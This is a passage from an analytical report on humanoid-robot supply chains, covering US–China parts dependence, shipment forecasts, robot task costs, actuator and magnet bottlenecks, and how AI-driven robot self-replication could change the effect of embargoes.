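American humanoids need Chinese magnets, and many Chinese humanoids use Nvidia's computers. Chinese parts makers also need Japanese and German machine tools. The Body Problem describes chokepoints on both sides but doesn't claim that they prevent conflict. The truce of late 2025, which both sides have largely kept, is possible evidence that they do, since each side had seen that the other could stop production lines within weeks.

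The weakness of this argument is that dependence is rarely equal, and by Hirschman's reasoning the side that can switch sooner has the advantage. If Chinese companies need nine months to replace Jetson and American companies need three years to replace Chinese magnets, both suffer at first, but from the tenth month only the United States does. Beijing might accept nine months of disruption to gain that advantage. Washington could restore the balance by threatening to restrict something else, such as data-centre chips, but then that threat would be deterring Beijing, rather than dependence within the robot industry.

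Each country is also trying to end its dependence through stockpiles, new factories and chips of its own. If one does so much faster, the other loses its leverage. A government that expects to lose its leverage soon may prefer to use it while it still can.

Recent events suggest that mutual dependence deters only the most damaging measures, if it deters any. The American rule on remote access and China's licences for legged robots appeared within two weeks of each other in November 2026, while the truce was in force. Neither measure stopped the other side's factories. Mutual dependence may explain why both governments chose narrow rules with licences instead of complete bans, but so would a wish to protect their own exporters. In a war over Taiwan, both reasons might matter little, and TSMC's factories would also be at risk.

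### A cost advantage that may not last

The Body Problem argues that most of the American dependence on Chinese robot parts is "a cost gap you can only close with investment." Tesla buys from Chinese suppliers because they are cheaper, quicker and already working at scale, even though other suppliers exist. American parts makers lack orders. A robot company could justify a new bearing plant if it made 150,000 humanoids a year, but not if it made 150. On this view, a Chinese embargo would raise prices and delay production for a while, but also give new suppliers the customers they need.

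This fits most of the evidence on reducers, batteries and assembly, but not dysprosium and terbium, for which Chinese refineries had no commercial competitor until 2025. Investment can also build more refineries, but a new one takes several years to open, and a robot maker can't wait that long.

A cost advantage can also become a chokepoint. TSMC started in 1987 well behind Intel, the leading American chipmaker, and offered to manufacture other companies' designs. Many of its customers gave up their own factories because using TSMC was cheaper. TSMC used their orders to pay for better equipment and gained experience with each new product, and by about 2018 it had overtaken Intel. Chinese actuator makers could build a similar lead if they spent the next decade filling orders for millions of robots while foreign competitors filled orders for only thousands.

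## Forecasts of robot numbers and what they imply

Chinese actuator makers can build such a lead only if customers order millions of robots. Robot makers worldwide will probably ship a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Forecasts for 2035 range from about 13 times to more than 100 times that number, and the higher ones assume that robots will soon do much more than they can today.

### The current forecasts

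Forecasters count different things. Goldman Sachs (2024) and the research firm Interact Analysis (*Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035*, 2026) count the humanoids that makers ship in a year. Morgan Stanley's long-range forecast (*Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*, 2025) and Bank of America's forecast (Lichtenberg, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, 2026) count every humanoid in use.

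The banks also forecast robot numbers for the next few years. Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026) gives Goldman's forecasts. Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only China. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) gives the one for 2026, and a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) gives the one for 2030.

| Forecaster and date | What it counts | Forecast |
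|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, February 2026 | Humanoids shipped in the year, world | 51,000 in 2026; 76,000 in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | Humanoids shipped in the year, China | 50,000 in 2026; 446,000 in 2030 |
| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | Humanoids shipped in the year, world | over 700,000 in 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs, January 2024 | Humanoids shipped in the year, world | 1.4 million in 2035 |
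| Morgan Stanley, April 2025 | Humanoids in use, world | 13 million in 2035; 1 billion in 2050 |
| Bank of America, March 2026 | Humanoids in use, world | 3 billion in 2060 |
| IFR, September 2026 | Industrial robots installed in the year, world | 655,000 in 2026; 806,000 in 2029 |

If humanoid shipments grew at a steady rate from 60,000 in 2026 to the 700,000 that Interact forecasts for 2035, they would total about 2.7 million robots. Even if none wore out, the world would have only about a fifth as many humanoids as Morgan Stanley expects. Goldman and Interact are closer on price. Dividing forecast revenue by forecast shipments gives an average of about $27,000 per robot for Goldman and $21,000 for Interact, so they disagree mainly about how many robots people will want.

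Forecasts for the years after 2035 differ mainly in how many humanoids they place in homes. Morgan Stanley expects 930 million humanoids to do simple, repetitive work for businesses in 2050, and 80 million to work in households. Bank of America, which bases its forecast on demographics, expects most of the 3 billion humanoids it forecasts to be in homes. A robot that can work safely around a toddler is much harder to build than one that carries boxes along a marked route.

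A single forecaster's range can also be wide. Roland Berger estimates that in 2035, assembling humanoids and running their supply chains could be worth $45 billion in its baseline scenario and $113 billion in its optimistic one. Even the lower figure exceeds Goldman's forecast of $38 billion for the entire market. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) says it is not obvious that the banks' numbers describe the same industry.

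### How earlier forecasts turned out

IFR has the best record, partly because it forecasts a mature market only a few years ahead. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) forecast that factories would install 575,000 industrial robots in 2025. They installed about 603,000, 5 percent more than forecast. IFR underestimated China by more, expecting growth of about 10 percent a year when the market grew 20 percent. It now expects average growth of 5 to 10 percent a year there through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

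Forecasts for humanoids have changed far more. In January 2024 Goldman Sachs quadrupled its year-old forecast for 2035, because the cost of materials had fallen 40 percent and it now expected robots to become profitable much sooner. China Money Network's figure of 6.5 million a year, which it attributes to Goldman, is more than four times the revised forecast and may come from a later edition or an optimistic scenario. On an older page, Goldman Sachs suggested that humanoids could pay for themselves in factories between 2025 and 2028, but few have done so with that period half over.

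EMEA Tribune reported Morgan Stanley's 2024 forecast as 40,000 humanoids by 2030, 8 million by 2040 and 63 million by 2050. Because the 63 million was for the United States only, the later forecast of 1 billion for 2050 does not mean that the bank raised its estimate sixteenfold. It has since raised the US figure for 2050 to 77.7 million.

Its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 rose from 14,000 to 28,000 in January and to 50,000 in June. Actual shipments passed the original 14,000 within six months. IDC counted more than 19,000 humanoids shipped in China in the first half of the year, or 77.9 percent of the world total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

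*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) also uses IDC figures. The 95 percent is probably the share of robots that Chinese companies made, and the 77.9 percent the share that stayed in China. If so, Chinese companies sold only about 4,300 humanoids abroad in six months, so Beijing has few foreign users to threaten.

### Will China make 100,000 humanoids in 2026?

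China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. One official gave that figure in July (Xinhua, *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year*, 2026), and another repeated it on 19 October (高, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026). Ke Jixin, a vice-minister, said China made about 20,000 in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 (刘, *人形机器人将迎产业化关键节点 预计全年产量超过10万台*, 2026).

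Independent counts are much lower. The research firm Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That leaves about 22,000 for the first half, which matches the figure in Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026), while IDC counted nearly 25,000. The ministry's total for China alone is at least 60 percent higher than either firm's total for the world.

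Some of the extra robots may be in warehouses, or at work for the companies that built them. The ministry may also count smaller or simpler machines. Its count for 2025 was also higher than MERICS's figure of 12,870 for Chinese production, which *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* quotes.

The target looks within reach by the ministry's own count. The ministry counted about 1.8 times as many humanoids as Counterpoint in the first half. If that ratio holds, 100,000 on the ministry's count equals about 55,000 on Counterpoint's. To reach that, makers would have to ship another 17,000 in the fourth quarter, hardly more than in the third. If they did, Goldman's forecast of 51,000 for the year would be slightly too low.

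The short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated shipments, although companies' own plans, such as Tesla's for 2025, have overestimated them. Neither record is much help in predicting 2035. Counterpoint found that most of this year's growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues, and a robot that greets visitors can sell well for years even if it can never replace a warehouse worker. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley itself warned of excess capacity after a research trip to Shenzhen.

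### What robots can do now

Most humanoids at work do one narrow job, and a person often controls them remotely, according to the IFR release on LiveNews.co.nz. But China's industry ministry counts more than 300 types of use under test, from warehouses to catering, and Japan Airlines has tested a humanoid for lifting heavy containers at Tokyo's Haneda airport.

Goldman's analysts visited or questioned eight Chinese companies in January 2026. Taibo reports that they found the industry shifting its focus from general-purpose robots to jobs suited to robots' current abilities, such as security patrols, guiding visitors and sorting goods in factories. A month later, after humanoids performed martial arts at China's Spring Festival gala, Goldman praised the hardware but noted that a rehearsed show reveals little about a robot's AI.

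Figure AI's work at BMW's South Carolina plant is the best-documented factory trial. The robot had to place three metal parts on a welding fixture every 84 seconds and place more than 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift. At 99 percent, a robot working at that pace would misplace a part about every 47 minutes, so somebody has to stay nearby. Figure AI also reported that the forearm, which packs many small motors and cables into a tight space, broke down more often than any other part of the robot.

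Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (2026), a newsletter that relies on a patent-search company's data, puts uptime in early deployments at 70 to 85 percent and the uptime factories need at 95 percent. It doesn't identify the deployments, so the range is only a rough guide. At those rates, a robot would be stopped for about two and a half to five hours of a 16-hour working day.

Other robots can already work for longer without help. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a pair of robot arms had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and another robot had folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. The company had let its model practise while people corrected its mistakes, and then trained it to choose the actions that worked better. This more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on some of the hardest tasks.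 The arms were on fixed or wheeled bases, so the robots didn't have to balance.

### Hands, safety and the cost of a task

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that developers are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light contact. Many humanoid companies train their robots on videos of people working, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Brooks expects robots trained this way to remain clumsy at tasks such as finding a key in a pocket.

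He also thinks that large walking robots are unsafe to stand near. A robot scaled up to twice the height weighs eight times as much and releases far more energy when it falls. Factories usually make a dangerous machine safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. McKinsey lists safe operation without fences as one of four conditions for commercial success, along with lower cost, better dexterity and sustained uptime.

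Recent AI models partly support Brooks's critics. The agent based on GPT-6 Astra could do some household tasks that a specialised robot model could not, which suggests that robots may need less task-specific training than he assumed, although the tasks were simulated. A better model can plan how to search a pocket, but the robot still needs sensors in its fingertips to feel the key, and McKinsey describes tactile sensors as a fragmented field with no dominant design. Models will probably improve at choosing what to do sooner than robots improve at handling small or soft things.

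Whether a company buys a humanoid depends on what each task costs. Suppose a humanoid costs $50,000, lasts three years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year. It's available for 4,000 hours a year, runs for 80 percent of them and works half as fast as a person, so each year it does the work a person would do in 1,600 hours. A worker who earns $30 an hour supervises several robots and helps when one gets stuck.

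| | Cost of one human hour's worth of work |
|---|---|
| Person | $30 |
| Robot, with one minder for every 3 robots | $42 |
| Robot, with one minder for every 10 robots | $24 |
| Robot as fast as a person, one minder for every 10 | $12 |

At three robots per minder, the work would cost $31 an hour even if the robot were free. Better reliability is therefore worth more to this buyer than a cheaper actuator. Demand could also rise very suddenly, because a software update could overnight make the same robot reliable enough to be worth buying, and parts makers can't expand that quickly.

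### From robots to joints

A typical factory arm has six joints, so industrial robots need about 3.6 million new joint drives a year:

603,000 arms × 6 = 3.6 million joints

3.6 million ÷ 20 joints per humanoid ≈ 181,000 humanoids

Once makers build about 181,000 humanoids a year, those robots will need as many joint drives as all the world's new factory arms. The 100,000 humanoids that China's ministry expects for 2026 would need 2 million drives. This compares only the number of drives; those in a heavy welding arm are much larger and more durable than those in a small humanoid.

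Some designs need more actuators. McKinsey reports that Tesla's Optimus has 28 joint actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands. According to Evidence Engineering, Figure AI has applied for a patent on a robot with 42 actuators in only seven sizes, which would let the company order each size in larger batches.

The next table uses the quantities per robot from the chapters on each part. The roller-screw row assumes a design with 14 linear joints.

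| Part | For 1 million humanoids a year | For 10 million a year | Present supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main joint drives | 20 million | 200 million | 3.6 million a year go into factory arms |
| Strain-wave reducers | 10 million | 100 million | capacity of about 4.1 million at Harmonic Drive Systems and Leaderdrive together |
| Planetary roller screws | 14 million | 140 million | no reliable figure |
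| Rare-earth magnets | 3,500 tonnes | 35,000 tonnes | about 250,000 tonnes a year |
| Dysprosium | 105 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes | 2,000–3,000 tonnes a year |
| Battery cells | 2 GWh | 20 GWh | 1,187 GWh a year in cars |

Without an embargo, roller screws would probably run short first. McKinsey rates the risk of a shortage as even more acute than for strain-wave reducers, because few companies make these screws, delivery is slow and buyers have few substitutes. The shortage would mainly affect large, strong humanoids such as Optimus, since many small ones have only rotary joints. Force sensors may run short at about the same time. Each six-axis sensor, which measures pushes and twists in every direction, needs slow individual calibration, and the car industry has no similar product whose factories could help increase supply. A robot can do without some of these sensors by estimating force from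 the current in its motors, though less accurately.

At ten million robots a year, dysprosium supply also becomes a serious problem. Humanoids would use between a third and half of today's dysprosium output, unless makers switched to magnets that need less of it. Batteries would still be easy to get.

Evidence Engineering's figures for a shortage of reduction gears can't be right. It predicts a shortfall of more than 80,000 gears by 2028, when it expects demand for 100,000 humanoids a year, and says that closing the gap would mean doubling the world's capacity. But Leaderdrive alone made more than 430,000 strain-wave gears in 2025, and 100,000 humanoids with 20 to 30 joints each would need at least two million reduction gears of some kind.

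Its estimate that a reducer maker needs 24 to 36 months to add capacity is more plausible and matters more. If humanoid output doubled every year from 100,000, it would pass one million in a little over three years and ten million in under seven. A supplier that needs three years to expand would have to order machines today for eight times its present sales, and few will take that risk. McKinsey describes the result as a trap in which suppliers won't invest until volumes rise, and volumes can't rise much until parts get cheaper. A sudden improvement in robots' abilities would therefore give suppliers that already had spare capacity unusual power over prices and delivery dates, and much of that capacity is now in China.

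### Robots that build robots

If AI models could do most design, research and office work, physical work would limit economic growth. An AI model might design a thousand houses in a day, but people or robots would still have to build them. A country with more robots could therefore get more from the same AI.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages in which AI might speed up industrial growth. First, AI would direct human workers task by task and reorganise factories around them, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They estimate that with today's physical technology and full automation of mental work, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. The last stage, in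 which very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, is much more speculative.

A rough formula shows what a doubling time depends on:

doubling time = 0.69 × cost of a robot and the equipment behind it ÷ value of new robots and equipment it makes in a year

Suppose a robot and its equipment cost $200,000, including the robot's share of every factory, mine and power station in its supply chain. If the robot works 8,000 hours a year as well as a person whose labour is worth $17.50 an hour, it produces $140,000 worth of new equipment a year, and the doubling time is about one year. If it works at half that speed for 80 percent of those hours, it produces $56,000 worth a year, and the doubling time is two and a half years. Wear, and any output that people consume instead of investing, would lengthen both doubling times.

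The formula also assumes that robots can do every job in the chain, which they can't today. Final assembly is one of the smaller obstacles. Evidence Engineering reports that assembling a humanoid by hand takes 40 to 60 hours. A robot that did 1,600 human hours' worth of work a year, as in the cost example, could therefore assemble about 32 others a year if it had the skill. But robots would also have to grind the screws, maintain the grinders, refine the dysprosium and build the refinery.

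Industrial output has doubled this quickly before. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. It converted car factories and hired millions of people, many of whom had never worked in a factory. This example supports Hadshar and Davidson's first stage, in which AI directs people, more than it supports the later stages. It doesn't show that a whole economy, including its mines and power stations, can keep doubling once it has used up its spare workers and buildings.

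Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued for much slower change two months earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect companies and institutions to take decades to reorganise around AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people have to learn from accidents and write rules as they go. Robots that work near people are one example. But a government that feared falling behind a rival might waive many of those rules, at least inside closed factories, where robots would build other robots.

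### Would an early lead last?

If two countries' robot stocks double at the same rate, the country that starts with ten times as many robots will always have ten times as many, and the gap in absolute numbers will grow every year. If the smaller stock doubles every nine months and the larger one every twelve, the smaller one takes ten years to catch up.

China's lead in humanoids is a poor measure of its starting position in such a race, because even 100,000 humanoids do a trivial amount of work compared with China's more than 100 million factory workers. In the stage when AI directs people, the advantage would come from those workers, the roughly 2.3 million industrial robots beside them, and nearby suppliers. China also starts ahead by that measure, and this lead would be harder to copy than a lead in humanoids.

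A lead might still shrink. The leading country's companies may sell robots and machine tools to its rivals, as Japan's did to China. A latecomer can also skip the early robots and buy only good ones. The robots of 2026 will be nearly worthless by the time robots can build factories, so having many of them will help mainly through the suppliers and skills developed in making them. And a country with better AI may get more work out of each machine. If American models let a robot work twice as fast as a Chinese one, that would make up for one doubling in robot numbers, but a tenfold lead is more than three doublings.

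### AI as a way round missing suppliers

The same progress in AI could weaken a supplier's leverage by shortening the replacement time. An AI model might design a new reducer, program the grinder, search for spare capacity among thousands of small workshops, and guide an inexperienced worker through the job with a headset. Such guidance would threaten Japan's parts makers in particular, because their advantage lies largely in know-how that competitors lack.

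How much time this saves depends on which steps take up the delay. Take the roller-screw line from the earlier example, which needed 18 months, and suppose the time divides as follows:

| Step | Without AI (months) | With very capable AI (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the screw and the process | 3 | 0.3 |
| Waiting for grinding machines | 9 | 9 |
| Installing and adjusting them | 3 | 1 |
| Testing screws until they wear out | 3 | 2 |
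| Total | 18 | 12.3 |

Making design ten times faster cuts the total delay by only about a third, because half of the original delay is spent waiting for another company's machines. AI could save more time by making the missing part unnecessary. If it redesigned the knee around a ball screw in two weeks, and testing took three months, the robot maker could resume production in under four months. Figure AI may be preparing for such a switch without AI's help. Evidence Engineering found seven Figure AI patents on cycloidal reducers, which would let the company use fewer strain-wave reducers.

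Dysprosium is harder to design around. AI could help engineers run motors cooler, so that the magnets need less of it, and might find a better magnet alloy. But going from a laboratory sample of a new alloy to a thousand tonnes would still take a lot of work, and a refinery still needs permits, tanks and ore. AI should help a great deal when a part is scarce because few people know how to make it, but it will help less when the shortage is of large plants, until robots can build them.

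Rapid AI progress therefore has two opposite effects on leverage, and their sizes can be compared. Suppose one country cuts off another, which builds no new robots until it finds a substitute, while the first country's stock keeps doubling. By the end, the first country has multiplied its relative lead by:

2^(replacement time ÷ doubling time)

| | Robots double every 3 years | Robots double every year |
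|---|---|---|
| Replacement takes 3 years | 2 times | 8 times |
| Replacement takes 1 year | 1.3 times | 2 times |

If AI speeds up growth in robot numbers and the replacement of suppliers equally, the effect of an embargo stays at a factor of two. It becomes much more serious only if robot numbers start to grow quickly while replacing suppliers remains slow.

Design and planning are mental work, so AI will probably speed them up before robots can run a whole supply chain. This favours the buyer for the next few years. Later, a country whose robot industry doubled every year would also have to be able to build magnet plants within about a year, because every factory in the chain would have to double. The dangerous combination in the table, eight times, could therefore last only if one country had robots that already built factories while the other had AI but too few robots to do the same.

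A country that anticipated this could stockpile magnets, but it would have to plan for growth. The assembler that makes 12,000 humanoids a year uses 42 tonnes of magnets. If it expects to double its output every year, it needs 588 tonnes to cover the next three years (84 + 168 + 336). These would cost about $59 million, a tenth of its present annual sales, which is still little compared with the cost of losing three doublings. It would be harder to get Beijing to license that many magnets for a robot maker, because they would be enough for fourteen years at its current rate of use.
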